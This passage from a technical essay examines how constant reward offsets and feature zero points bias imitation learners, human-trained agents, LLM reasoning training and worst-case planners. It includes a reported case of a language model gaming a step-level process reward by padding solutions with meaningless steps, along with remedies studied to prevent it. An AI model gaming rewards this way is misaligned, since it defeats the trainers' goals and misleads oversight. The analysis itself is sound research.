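| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D with D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Learned end-state reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With −log(1 − D), the agents stayed in the grid until the time limit, which Jena and colleagues call survival bias. The opposite, termination bias, is clearest with D fixed at 0.5, where the agent got no information from the expert and lost 0.69 reward per step. It solved Empty every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode before the time limit. In GoToDoor it went to the nearest door. (The paper's text gives its success rate there as 0.25, the chance that this door is red, but the results table gives 0.38.)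 The learned end-state reward also did no better than chance in GoToDoor. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the single end state, which gives the agent much the same reward whichever door it opens.

They recommend log D − log(1 − D), which they call neutral because it can be positive or negative. An agent that repeats a loop then loses on the wrong actions what it gains on the expert ones. The evidence is promising but limited. Each success rate comes from 60 runs, so the lead over log D in GoToDoor is only two or three runs. All five tasks also reward finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that the same formula encouraged agents to stop early in tasks where they should stay alive. At the start of training, the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so D is mostly below 0.5 and the average step has a negative reward. The neutral formula also has a reference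 point. An action gets a reward of 0, the same as ending the episode, when the classifier can't tell whether it came from the expert or the agent.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, reduced the problem to two tests. In both, an agent can alternate between two states for up to ten steps or leave for a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave. The tasks differ only by an offset of 2 per step. Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL on both, with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour in EarlyTerm−, and the third had the opposite result. All three implement the same published algorithm, so a researcher who tested one implementation on one task could have concluded that GAIL works perfectly or not at all.

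### Comparisons, praise and loops

Freire and colleagues also tested a program that learns from comparisons between pairs of trajectory segments. Its performance ranged from expert to random depending on the seed. The program compared only segments of equal length, which all have the same return in these tasks, so the comparisons did not distinguish a reward of +1 per step from −1. The agent therefore kept the reward from its random initialisation.

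Equal-length comparisons are common, and learning a reward from them often works despite this problem. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that one reason is that people who compare two segments judge how good the decisions were, not how much reward each segment collected. A program that fits a reward to such judgements learns the optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where V*(s) is the best possible expected return from state s. The advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for worse actions.

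Using the exact advantage as a reward does no harm. If the best action in every state scores 0, the best possible return from every state is also 0, and the agent gets it by taking the best action each time. It can't gain by looping, nor by stopping early, because an ending is also worth 0. The reference point in each state is the best available action.

The guarantee fails if the learned scores are wrong, and comparing segments of equal length can't correct a constant error in them. Knox and colleagues find that the effect of such an error depends on the highest total score available from any loop, meaning a segment that begins and ends in the same state. Suppose an agent in a corridor receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the exit. A step away from the exit has an advantage of −2 because it adds two steps to the route, and the step back has an advantage of 0. An error of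 +0.5 per step raises the loop's total from −2 to −1, and the agent still walks to the exit. An error of +1.5 per step raises the total to +1, and an agent that doesn't discount future rewards goes back and forth forever.

Human trainers can create the same kind of loop when they reward an agent directly, for example by pressing a key while it moves. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, report that trainers tend to give more positive than negative reward. Suppose a trainer wants a robot to come to her, and gives it +1 for each step in her direction and nothing for other steps. She means each +1 as approval of a single step, but the robot adds them up. It can collect 1 every two steps indefinitely by stepping forward and back, whereas reaching her ends the episode and it collects nothing more. Knox and Stone call this the problem of "positive circuits".

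Knox and Stone investigated this problem in six experiments, four of them new user studies, and their results support two solutions. One is to make the agent short-sighted. An agent with a discount factor γ of 0 compares only the immediate rewards of its actions, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change its choices. Earlier researchers had already made their agents more short-sighted, apparently without noticing the pattern. With hand-written rewards, γ is rarely below 0.9, but Knox and Stone found values of 0.7 and 0.75 in several projects with human trainers. Even the agent in the project with γ = 0.99 was short-sighted, because its steps lasted 5 milliseconds and a reward one second ahead counted for only about 13 per cent of its full value.

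The drawback is that a short-sighted agent needs the trainer's guidance in every situation, because it can't work out a route from a reward at the destination. The alternative is to make the task continuing, so that the agent keeps going after it reaches the goal and later rewards still count as consequences of reaching it. Reaching the goal then no longer cuts off further praise. In simple tasks this reduced the problem, sometimes removed it, and let agents learn successfully with a high γ. It was less reliable when the agent updated its estimates mainly for states near its current position. The trainers' generally positive feedback then caused trouble in continuing tasks too.

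### Paying a language model by the step

A language model that solves a mathematics problem also determines how long its episode lasts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this process as a Markov decision process in which the states are partial solutions, the actions are tokens (words or pieces of words) and the reward comes from fixed rules or a trained model. The model can write its answer after five steps of reasoning or five hundred, so a reward for each step has the same weakness as the trainer's praise.

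Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this directly in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used a process reward model, a network that estimates whether the reasoning is correct up to a given step. To train it, they had another model complete each partial solution eight times, and labelled the partial solution's last step correct if any completion reached the right answer. A pointless step therefore counts as correct if at least one completion still reaches the right answer. They then trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on the sum of the reward model's step scores plus a success reward for a correct final answer.

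The model learned to write more and more steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, the useful steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, the meaningless ones scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the whole solution totalled 146.42. The meaningless steps still added to the total because the process reward model's scores are never negative. In the main experiments, a correct answer added 5, so 39 steps at 0.13 each would add more.

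A negative c, which subtracts a constant from each step's reward, doesn't always remedy this. When Gao and colleagues tested it on solutions they had padded with nonsense or repeated steps, the padded versions could still score higher than the originals. A copy of a good step scores nearly as high as the original, so a penalty large enough to discourage copying would also give almost every useful step a negative reward. Dividing the score by the solution's length didn't reliably solve the problem either.

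Their own remedies are called Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score p and removes anything above zero:

reward = min(p − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, for example, a step that scores 0.97 earns 0 and one that scores 0.13 earns −0.77, so additional steps can't raise the total. But a reward that is never positive, such as log D in imitation learning, favours stopping early, so Clip depends on the success reward to keep the model working on the problem.

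Delta pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing beyond the success reward. For a solution with four steps the total is

(p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) + p₃ = p₁

All later scores cancel, much as the potentials cancel in potential shaping, leaving a total of p₁. Adding an offset c to every score changes this total to p₁ + c, regardless of the number of steps. (A one-step solution is an exception, because its only step is the last and earns no step reward.) Delta thus removes the effect of the offset without anyone needing to know its size, whereas Clip needs a suitable η.

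Gao and colleagues measured the accuracy of the trained models on MATH, a collection of competition problems:

| Training reward | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90 |
| Success reward only | 30.58 |
| With raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 |
| With normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 |
| With normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 |
| With Clip | 30.30 |
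| With Delta | 30.68 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

An epoch is one pass through the training problems. Normalising the scores only delayed the collapse, presumably because it puts zero near the average step, so the model still gains by repeating any step that scores above average. The clearest result in the table is that Clip and Delta prevented the collapse. Whether the step scores helped the model learn once the incentive to pad was gone is less certain. The best combination is only 0.86 percentage points above the success reward alone, and for the strongest model in the study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 83.30 to 83.38 per cent. Gao and colleagues also tried a learned reward that the model receives just once, at the end of its solution. It reached 30.57 per cent and produced no padding, as expected, because a constant in a reward that every solution receives exactly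 once raises the reward for long and short solutions equally.

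## How a shift of features flips a worst-case planner's choice

When an agent has a single reward function, adding a constant to it matters only if the agent can influence how long the episode lasts. If the agent has several candidate reward functions, a constant added to one of them can matter even when every episode is equally long, because each candidate has its own zero and a cautious agent compares values across candidates. In the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such an agent can change its choice when an engineer merely re-encodes the features.

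### Planning for the worst candidate

The simplest way to use a list of candidates is to choose the trajectory with the highest average return. If candidate i has probability pᵢ, that average is

Σ pᵢ(wᵢ·φ) = (Σ pᵢwᵢ)·φ

The right-hand side is the return under the mean of the candidate weights. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore acts as if it were certain of the mean weights, however much the candidates differ. If the two candidates with lava weights of −10 and +10 are equally likely, the mean lava weight is 0, so Alice's robot drives through lava whenever that is shorter. It would have done the same with the reward she wrote, so it gains nothing from representing its uncertainty.

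Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst candidate instead. Their equation 7 chooses the trajectory whose lowest return across the candidates is highest:

ξ* = argmax_ξ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

A lava cell now counts as −10 in the worst case, and the robot goes round it if the detour costs less than that. Equation 8 takes the minimum separately at each step, where sₜ is the state at step t:

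ξ* = argmax_ξ Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

The per-step planner is more pessimistic than the trajectory-wide one, because the worst candidate can change from one cell to the next. Suppose a route crosses one cell of mud and one of ice. One candidate gives mud −3 and ice +1, and the other gives mud +2 and ice −3. The route's return is −2 under the first and −1 under the second, so the trajectory-wide minimum is −2. The per-step planner scores the route at −6, although no candidate gives both cells −3.

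The per-step planner still has practical advantages. It turns the candidates into one number per cell, which an ordinary planning program can use, whereas the trajectory-wide minimum doesn't split into rewards for individual states. It was also substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect the reason is their limited sample of candidates. The per-step planner can rely on a different sample to give each dangerous kind of terrain a low reward, while the trajectory-wide planner needs a single sample that gives low rewards to all of them at once.

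### Stay, Road and Shortcut

Suppose a delivery robot starts the day with four units of charge and seven parcels. It can stay at the depot, follow the road, or take a shortcut over a steep hill, which drains the battery but leaves time for more deliveries. All three options last the whole day. The features are the charge left in the evening and the number of parcels delivered. After learning, the robot has two candidate rewards. Candidate A has a weight of 1 on charge and 0 on parcels, and candidate B has the reverse. Real candidates would rarely be so extreme, but these simplify the arithmetic.

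| Option | Value under A | Value under B | Lowest value | Average, equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Road | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |

The worst-case planner takes the road, and an agent that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut.

Suppose an engineer records the change in charge since the morning instead of the charge left, so that a full battery counts as 0 and an empty one as −4. This adds φ₀ = (−4, 0) to the features of every option. Another engineer might leave the battery feature alone and record the number of deliveries minus a target of seven, which adds φ₀ = (0, −7).

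| Option | Original encoding | Change in charge | Shortfall in parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, −7) |
| Road | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) | (2, −5) |
| Shortcut | (0, 7) | (−4, 7) | (0, 0) |
| Worst-case choice | Road | Stay | Shortcut |

The three encodings contain the same information, and by Proposition 1 the robot infers the same things about its owner from each, yet it does something different each time. An agent that maximises expected reward still chooses the shortcut under all three, because its averages all fall by 2 under one re-encoding and by 3.5 under the other, which keeps the shortcut 1.5 ahead.

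The example in the appendix has only two actions, and we can reproduce it by closing the road, which leaves Stay and Shortcut. These tie at 0 under the original encoding. Stay wins by 0 to −4 if the engineer records the change in charge, and Shortcut wins by 0 to −7 if the engineer records the shortfall in parcels. In both cases, the robot picks the option whose features are all zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly undesirable, since the zeros of an encoding are usually arbitrary, and conclude that "rewards need a reference point".

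With two candidates, only the difference between their offsets matters. Let d be the constant added to B's values minus the constant added to A's. With all three options open, the planner chooses Shortcut when d is below −2, Road when it is between −2 and 2, and Stay when it is above 2. Recording the change in charge gives d = 4, where A gives the lower value for every option, so the robot maximises A. At d = −7, it maximises B. A large enough difference in offsets therefore makes the worst-case planner plan for a single candidate instead of hedging between the two.

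### When the option at zero wins

The two-action example follows a general rule. If we subtract the features of any option x from those of every option, x's features all become zero. A worst-case planner then chooses x unless some other option is better than x under every candidate reward function.

To prove this, note that x now has the value wᵢ·(φ(x) − φ(x)) = 0 under each candidate, so its lowest value is 0. Any other option y has the value wᵢ·(φ(y) − φ(x)), which is the margin by which candidate i prefers y to x. If this margin is zero or negative for even one candidate, the lowest value of y is at most 0 and y can't overtake x. If the margin is positive for all of them, the lowest value of y is positive and x loses. (The two tie when y is never worse than x and exactly as good under at least one candidate.)

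Adding candidates to the list can only make x harder to beat. If the robot has never seen some terrain, its samples will usually include a few that give the terrain a large negative weight, and then no route across it can beat an option that avoids it and scores zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

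The proof assumes that the planner must commit to one option. If it can also choose at random, it rejects x whenever some lottery over the other options is better under every candidate. Randomising changes the result under the original encoding, because staying with probability 7/11 and taking the shortcut with probability 4/11 has an expected value of 28/11 (about 2.55) under both candidates, which is better than the road's 2. Randomising doesn't help once Stay is at zero, because every alternative is then worse than Stay under A, or once Shortcut is at zero, because every alternative is then worse than Shortcut under B.

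Adding the same constant k to every candidate reward function raises each option's lowest value by k and leaves the options' order unchanged. A shift of the features can change that order because it adds wᵢ·φ₀, which generally differs between candidates. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which studies a pessimistic method for learning from comparisons, notes that uniform shifts of all returns can't be identified but don't affect the optimisation of a policy. That is true of any single reward function, but for a minimum over several candidates it holds only if they all shift by the same amount.

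Constraining the weights can remove some of these differences. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero to make them identifiable. If an engineer then adds the same number to every feature, wᵢ·φ₀ is zero for every candidate, so the rewards don't change. Adding 10 to only one feature still shifts each candidate's reward by 10 times its weight on that feature.

The per-step planner can also develop a termination bias. If some state has all its features at zero, every other state earns 0 or less unless it is better than that state under every candidate. A robot that can end its episode early may therefore have a reason to do so.

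### Other cautious rules

Taking the minimum is an extreme form of caution. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that it can make a robot far too conservative, for example by treating every unfamiliar patch of red floor as possible lava. They use conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average value over the worst candidates. A number α sets how many to include, namely those that make up the worst 1 − α of the probability. At α = 0 CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the minimum. A finite list of samples can't always be divided at exactly the right point, so Brown and colleagues use a formula that handles any distribution:

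CVaR = max_σ ( σ − E[max(σ − v, 0)] / (1 − α) )

Here v is the option's value under a randomly drawn candidate, and σ is whichever number makes the result largest. With two equally likely candidates, CVaR is the lower value for any α of 0.5 or more. At α = 0.25, the worst three quarters of the probability include all of the lower value's share and half of the higher value's, so CVaR is (2 × lower + higher)/3. The shortcut then scores 2.33, the road 2 and staying 1.33. If the engineer records the change in charge instead, staying scores 0, the shortcut −0.33 and the road −0.67. An α of 0.25 is mild caution compared with the values of 0.9 and above that Brown and colleagues describe as typical, but the re-encoding still changes the robot's choice from taking the shortcut to staying at the depot.

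Another common rule subtracts the variance across candidates from the mean. The road scores 2, staying 2 − 4 = −2 and the shortcut 3.5 − 12.25 = −8.75. With the change in charge, staying scores 0, the road −4 and the shortcut −28.75, so the robot stays. The formula for the variance of a sum explains the change. If c is the offset, which differs between candidates, then

Var(v + c) = Var(v) + Var(c) + 2 Cov(v, c)

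Var(c) is the same for every option, but the covariance depends on how an option's values vary with the offsets. Lowering A's values by 4 makes the values more even for an option that A favours and less even for one that B favours.

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, state two axioms that help sort these rules. First, if one option is at least as good as another in every case, its rating must be at least as high. Second, adding the same amount to an option in every case must raise its rating by that amount. The second axiom covers the shared constant but not an offset that depends on which candidate is right. The minimum and CVaR satisfy both axioms, but mean minus variance can violate the first. For example, an option worth 1 under A and 10 under B scores 5.5 − 20.25 = −14.75, so it loses to an option worth 0 under both candidates.

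One of the rules that Shen and colleagues discuss makes the effect of an offset especially clear. The entropic rule rates an option at

(1/λ) log Σ pᵢ exp(λvᵢ)

where a negative λ makes the agent cautious. For small λ this is roughly the mean plus λ/2 times the variance (the paper's expansion omits the factor of one half). Adding cᵢ to candidate i multiplies its term in the sum by exp(λcᵢ), which has the same effect on the agent's choice as multiplying the candidate's probability by that factor. With λ = −1, recording the change in charge makes the robot act as if A were e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as B, although its actual beliefs are still even. An engineer who thought of it as a matter of units has in effect overruled the posterior.

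Some planners reverse the order of the two optimisations. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018), the robot finds the best possible reward under each candidate, picks the candidate with the lowest best reward, and plans for that candidate alone. In our example, the best values are 4 under A and 7 under B, so the robot plans for A and stays. If the engineer instead records the shortfall in parcels, the best value under B drops to 0, and the robot plans for B and takes the shortcut. In the paper's demonstration, a risk-averse robot responded to more uncertainty by reducing its feature counts. Whether that is cautious depends on what the features count, such as the charge used or the charge left.

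| Rule | Original encoding | Stay at zero | Shortcut at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value | Road | Stay | Shortcut |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | Shortcut | Stay | Shortcut |
| Mean minus variance | Road | Stay | Shortcut |
| Entropic rule, λ = −1 | Road | Stay | Shortcut |
| Best plan for the worst candidate | Stay | Stay | Shortcut |
| Expected reward | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut |

Expected reward is the exception because an offset adds the same amount, Σ pᵢcᵢ, to every option. Suppose f rates an option by its list of values v, and any list of offsets c changes every option's rating by the same amount g(c). Then f(v + c) = f(v) + g(c), and if f is continuous, it must be a weighted sum of the values plus a constant. Such a rating doesn't depend on how much the candidates disagree. A cautious rule that responds to disagreement therefore needs a convention for where each candidate's zero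 lies.

The effect also appears with a learned posterior. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 candidate rewards from one demonstration in a gridworld of white and red cells. With α = 0.95, a planner that used only CVaR took a shortcut through a red cell when it used raw returns, but avoided red cells entirely when it measured each return against the demonstrator's.

### Could the engineer choose a meaningful zero?

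One could blame careless encoding, since some quantities have an obvious zero. In another experiment by Brown and colleagues, a factory decides when to replace ageing machine parts and is uncertain what leaving them alone will cost. An agent that maximised expected reward never replaced anything, while one with α = 0.99 and no weight on the average always replaced parts in the oldest machines. Zero means no cost under every candidate reward function here, so comparing the candidates' values directly is reasonable.

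The delivery robot shows why this doesn't always work. Zero could reasonably mean an empty battery or an unchanged one, and no deliveries or a full round of seven, but these options lead to different choices. When the features are the outputs of a neural network, nobody has chosen their zeros. Engineers also routinely subtract each feature's average over the training data, which sets a reference point whether or not they intend it.

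A more principled option would be to set zero at the expected return without the agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call this the baseline value and treat anything below it as detrimental. If a robot knocks over a vase, its return falls below the baseline, but not nearly far enough to count as a catastrophe. They use this threshold to distinguish harmful outcomes from merely suboptimal ones and don't discuss worst-case planning.

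Marklund and colleagues average their baseline over the designer's uncertainty about the reward, which gives a single number. A worst-case planner would need a separate baseline for each candidate reward. If the delivery robot would otherwise sit at the depot, the averaged baseline is the average of 4 and 0, which is 2. Subtracting 2 everywhere doesn't change how the options rank, so the robot still takes the road. If the engineer instead subtracts the baseline separately under each candidate, 4 under A and 0 under B, the robot stays at the depot. A meaningful zero therefore has to be an outcome valued separately under each candidate, and choosing that outcome is a decision about what the robot does when in doubt.

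### Could the robot simply maximise expected reward?

Another reply is to drop worst-case planning and maximise expected reward, which needs no reference point and can produce cautious behaviour if the robot expects to learn more. Suppose the robot can phone its owner to find out whether A or B is right, and the call lowers the reward by k under either candidate. It then stays if A is right and takes the shortcut if B is right, for an average reward of 5.5 − k. Taking the shortcut immediately averages 3.5, so calling is better when k is less than 2. Offsets don't affect this comparison, because they change both averages equally.

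*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) pursues a similar idea. Its agent keeps a broad distribution over rewards so that it can still optimise any of them later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. But the robot needs a chance to ask before it does something irreversible. If it has to choose at once between a long detour and lava with an average weight of 0, it will cross the lava to maximise expected reward.

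Theoretical results also support pessimism when the data are sparse. Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which a policy that follows the single most likely reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has learned from. Under certain assumptions about how well the data cover the good responses, a pessimistic method's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. The first result is about the most likely reward, not the average over a posterior, so it is only indirect evidence against maximising expected reward.

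Expected reward depends on a convention too, the relative scale of the candidates. Multiplying A's values by five doesn't change what A prefers, but it raises the average for staying to 10 and makes the robot stay. An observer who knows how noisy the choices are can learn the scale from them, but not the constant. This is an advantage of expected reward, and I expect it to be the better choice where a robot can easily ask questions. But it doesn't provide the protection from unfamiliar terrain that led Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to plan for the worst case.

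### What later planners do

Later planners have not always used a reference point. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends the CVaR planner to continuous movements and unknown dynamics. The planner can subtract the demonstrator's return, but the main derivation uses the raw return "for simplicity". *Be Considerate* (2021) includes a rule that maximises the worst-case future return across several value functions without any offset, and a variant that compares each value with the starting state's.

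In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) choose one set of weights before the robot sets out. A terrain whose weight is too uncertain gets the lowest weight in the allowed range, and every other terrain gets its average weight. In a simulated village, the robot completely avoided the dangerous terrain in two of three test scenarios. The method section doesn't specify a reference point, but the rule makes sense only if a feature is 0 where its terrain is absent. If an engineer encoded mud with a feature that is 1 everywhere except on mud, a negative lowest weight would penalise all other ground and make mud attractive.

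*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) builds directly on the work of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The robot moves through batches of 12 × 12 gridworlds. For each batch, it asks which of several reward functions performs best in each grid, and a program with access to the true reward answers in place of a human. While the robot is still uncertain, it plans with a cautious reward for each cell, which is either the lowest reward across 10 or 100 samples or the mean minus 1 or 100 times the variance.

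Neither version sets a reference point. Liampas mentions baseline features as one of several ways to plan cautiously in the earlier work, as though they were an alternative to the worst case, but in the original argument the worst case is meaningful only because of them. In practice, the encoding still supplies a zero, because a cell with all its features at 0 has the same reward under every sample and so looks perfectly safe. In the experiment that introduces new features in batches, a feature is 0 until its batch arrives, so the absence of anything new serves as the reference point. This is sensible for something like lava, though nobody appears to have chosen it for that reason.

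The cautious robots in these experiments tended to stay near the start, and Liampas warns that such planners may ignore their goal, a problem known as blindness to success. He attributes it to how heavily they penalise variance. The zero of the features could also contribute, because the minimum rule prefers an all-zero cell to any cell that is worse under even one sample. The experiments vary the planning rule and the batches but not the zero, so they can't separate the two explanations. The problem disappeared as the robot learned, and the cautious planner reached the best performance at the same time as the one that maximised expected reward. By then the posterior had nearly settled on one reward function, and with a single candidate there are no differing offsets to distort the choice.

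## Setting the initial state or a default action to zero

The delivery robot's behaviour stops depending on how engineers encode its features if they all measure from the same place. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose three reference points, and the most straightforward is the state in which the robot starts. The planner subtracts that state's features, φ(s₀), from the features of every option before it takes the minimum:

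ξ* = argmax_ξ minᵢ wᵢ·(φ(ξ) − φ(s₀))

The delivery robot starts the day with four units of charge and no deliveries, so φ(s₀) is (4, 0), and subtracting it gives the same features as recording the change in charge. The lowest values are 0 for staying, −2 for the road and −4 for the shortcut, so the robot stays. If an engineer re-encodes the features by adding φ₀ to all of them, φ₀ appears in both φ(ξ) and φ(s₀) and cancels, so the robot stays under every such encoding.

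The per-step planner subtracts φ(s₀) from the features of every cell, so standing at the start for the whole run has a value of 0. If the episode can end early and later steps earn 0, ending it has the same value as standing at the start for the remaining time.

### Staying put when in doubt

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues like this reference point because it makes the robot stay where it is, or try to, when it is very uncertain about the reward. Lesser uncertainty doesn't always stop it from moving. Suppose Alice's robot starts on dirt, with weights of 0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass, 1 for the target and either −10 or +10 for lava. Relative to the starting cell, dirt is worth 0, grass −0.3 and the target 0.9 under both candidate rewards, while lava is worth −10.1 or 9.9. If the robot can reach the target over dirt, it does, because both candidates rate the target above the start. If lava surrounds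 the target, crossing one lava cell to reach it has a lowest value of −9.2, so the robot stays where it is.

For the same reason, the robot would pass up unfamiliar gold, however valuable. If the delivery robot could make 700 deliveries by the shortcut instead of seven, the shortcut's lowest value would still be −4, because candidate A gives parcels no weight. The probability of A matters only because it affects whether A is sampled. If A had a probability of 1 per cent, a list of ten samples would include it about 10 per cent of the time and a list of 100 samples about 63 per cent of the time. Whether the robot leaves the depot would depend largely on how many samples the engineer drew.

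In economics, Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* applies a similar rule to people. It drops the assumption that a person can rank any two options and adds an inertia assumption, that the person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. If we take "prefer" to mean that the alternative is better under every candidate, this is the delivery robot's rule for leaving the depot. The rule is reasonable when the status quo is tolerable and the person can keep it.

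### When the default is a crash

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Returning to the initial state doesn't necessarily help, because the car may already be moving when a person hands over the controls.

Suppose a car will crash if it does nothing. An engineer who sets the value of that outcome to zero measures every other outcome against a crash. The car can also follow the road or swerve onto gravel, and candidate reward functions C and D differ on the value of swerving onto gravel and on how bad a crash is.

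| Option | Value under C | Value under D | Lowest value, crash at zero | Lowest value, road at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing and crash | −100 | −10 | 0 | −100 |
| Follow the road | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Swerve onto the gravel | −50 | 5 | 15 | −50 |

When the crash is set to zero, the car swerves, even though under C swerving is half as bad as crashing. Both options score so far above a crash under C that every minimum comes from D, which penalizes a crash less, so the bad default removes the planner's caution.

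*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar loss of caution in an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the penalty compares the agent's behaviour with doing nothing, and doing nothing means a crash, the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

The result is worse if the candidates disagree about whether a crash is bad, which can happen when the demonstrations contain no crashes. If D valued a crash at +10 instead of −10, the lowest value would be −10 for following the road and −5 for swerving, so the car would do nothing and crash. A worst-case planner chooses whatever is set to zero when every alternative has a negative lowest value, even if the outcome never appeared in the demonstrations.

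Following the road would be a better zero point, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest having experts write a policy they know is safe. They add that this takes time and isn't always feasible, and they regard safe defaults for continuous control as an open problem.

### A zero that moves with the robot

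Robots usually replan as they go, and an engineer might treat the current state as the initial state each time. This can make a robot reverse its plan even if it has learned nothing new.

Suppose the delivery robot can end the day in one of three places: the depot, a charger in the loading bay, or the market. It can reach the market only by way of the charger. The features are the robot's charge and the number of parcels the whole firm delivers. If the robot stays on the charger, it blocks the bay and the firm delivers two fewer parcels. Candidate A still values only charge, and B only parcels.

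| End of the day | Charge | Parcels | Lowest value, depot at zero | Lowest value, charger at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 4 | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| Charger | 7 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Market | 5 | 6 | 1 | −2 |

In the morning, the market is better than the depot under both candidates, so the robot sets out. When it reaches the charger and replans, going on to the market would use two units of charge and going back would use three. It stays on the charger, which it rated in the morning as worse than not leaving.

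Keeping the depot at zero all day prevents the reversal, provided the robot also keeps counting its gains and losses so far. A trajectory-wide planner that adds up only future rewards leaves out a gain of 3 under A and a loss of 2 under B. Because these offsets differ between candidates, leaving them out has the same effect as moving the zero to the charger. The per-step planner doesn't have this problem if its zero is fixed, because its value for each cell never changes.

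Decision theorists call a rule dynamically consistent if the plan that looks best beforehand still looks best later. According to *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), essentially all non-Bayesian decision rules can violate this. A standard response is to assume a "sophisticated" agent that foresees its own changes of mind and works backwards from the last decision. A sophisticated delivery robot would foresee getting stuck on the charger, so it would stay at the depot, which avoids the loss but means it never reaches the market.

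*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) studies the same difficulty for people who minimise regret, which is the gap between what they got and the best they could have got had they known the true state of the world. The best available option is the zero, which can change when an option disappears. In one example, a student can study for two days before an exam, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. If she compares only the plans still open to her, she can decide today to study tomorrow and then change her mind the next day. She doesn't procrastinate if she keeps the plan of studying on both days in the comparison after forgoing it.

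Halpern and Leung prove that keeping forgone options in the comparison prevents such reversals when the person learns nothing new. When new information arrives, this is still necessary, but the person's beliefs must also meet a further condition. Similarly, the depot should remain the delivery robot's zero even if the robot can no longer go back there.

### Baselines in measures of side effects

Researchers who want to stop agents from breaking things on the way to a goal also need something to compare with, which they call a baseline. In the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives at each step

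r(sₜ, aₜ) − β d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. One such measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. Another, attainable utility, is the average absolute change in how much reward the agent could still collect under each of a set of arbitrary reward functions.

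These measures penalise change, whereas a reference point only fixes a zero. To see the difference, we can apply the same averages to the delivery robot's gains under A and B, measured from the depot:

| Option | Gains under A and B | Lowest gain | Average absolute change | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the shortcut | −4, 7 | −4 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Go to the market | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

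The market is better than the depot under both candidates. The worst-case planner assigns it a value of +1, while a penalty on all change subtracts 1 for going there and a penalty on losses alone subtracts 0. Neither kind of penalty can add reward for a change, so the incentive to act has to come from the task reward r.

The baselines still fail in ways that matter for choosing a zero. The most obvious baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. With either of the two measures above, the agent took the sushi off the belt to keep the world as it was, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

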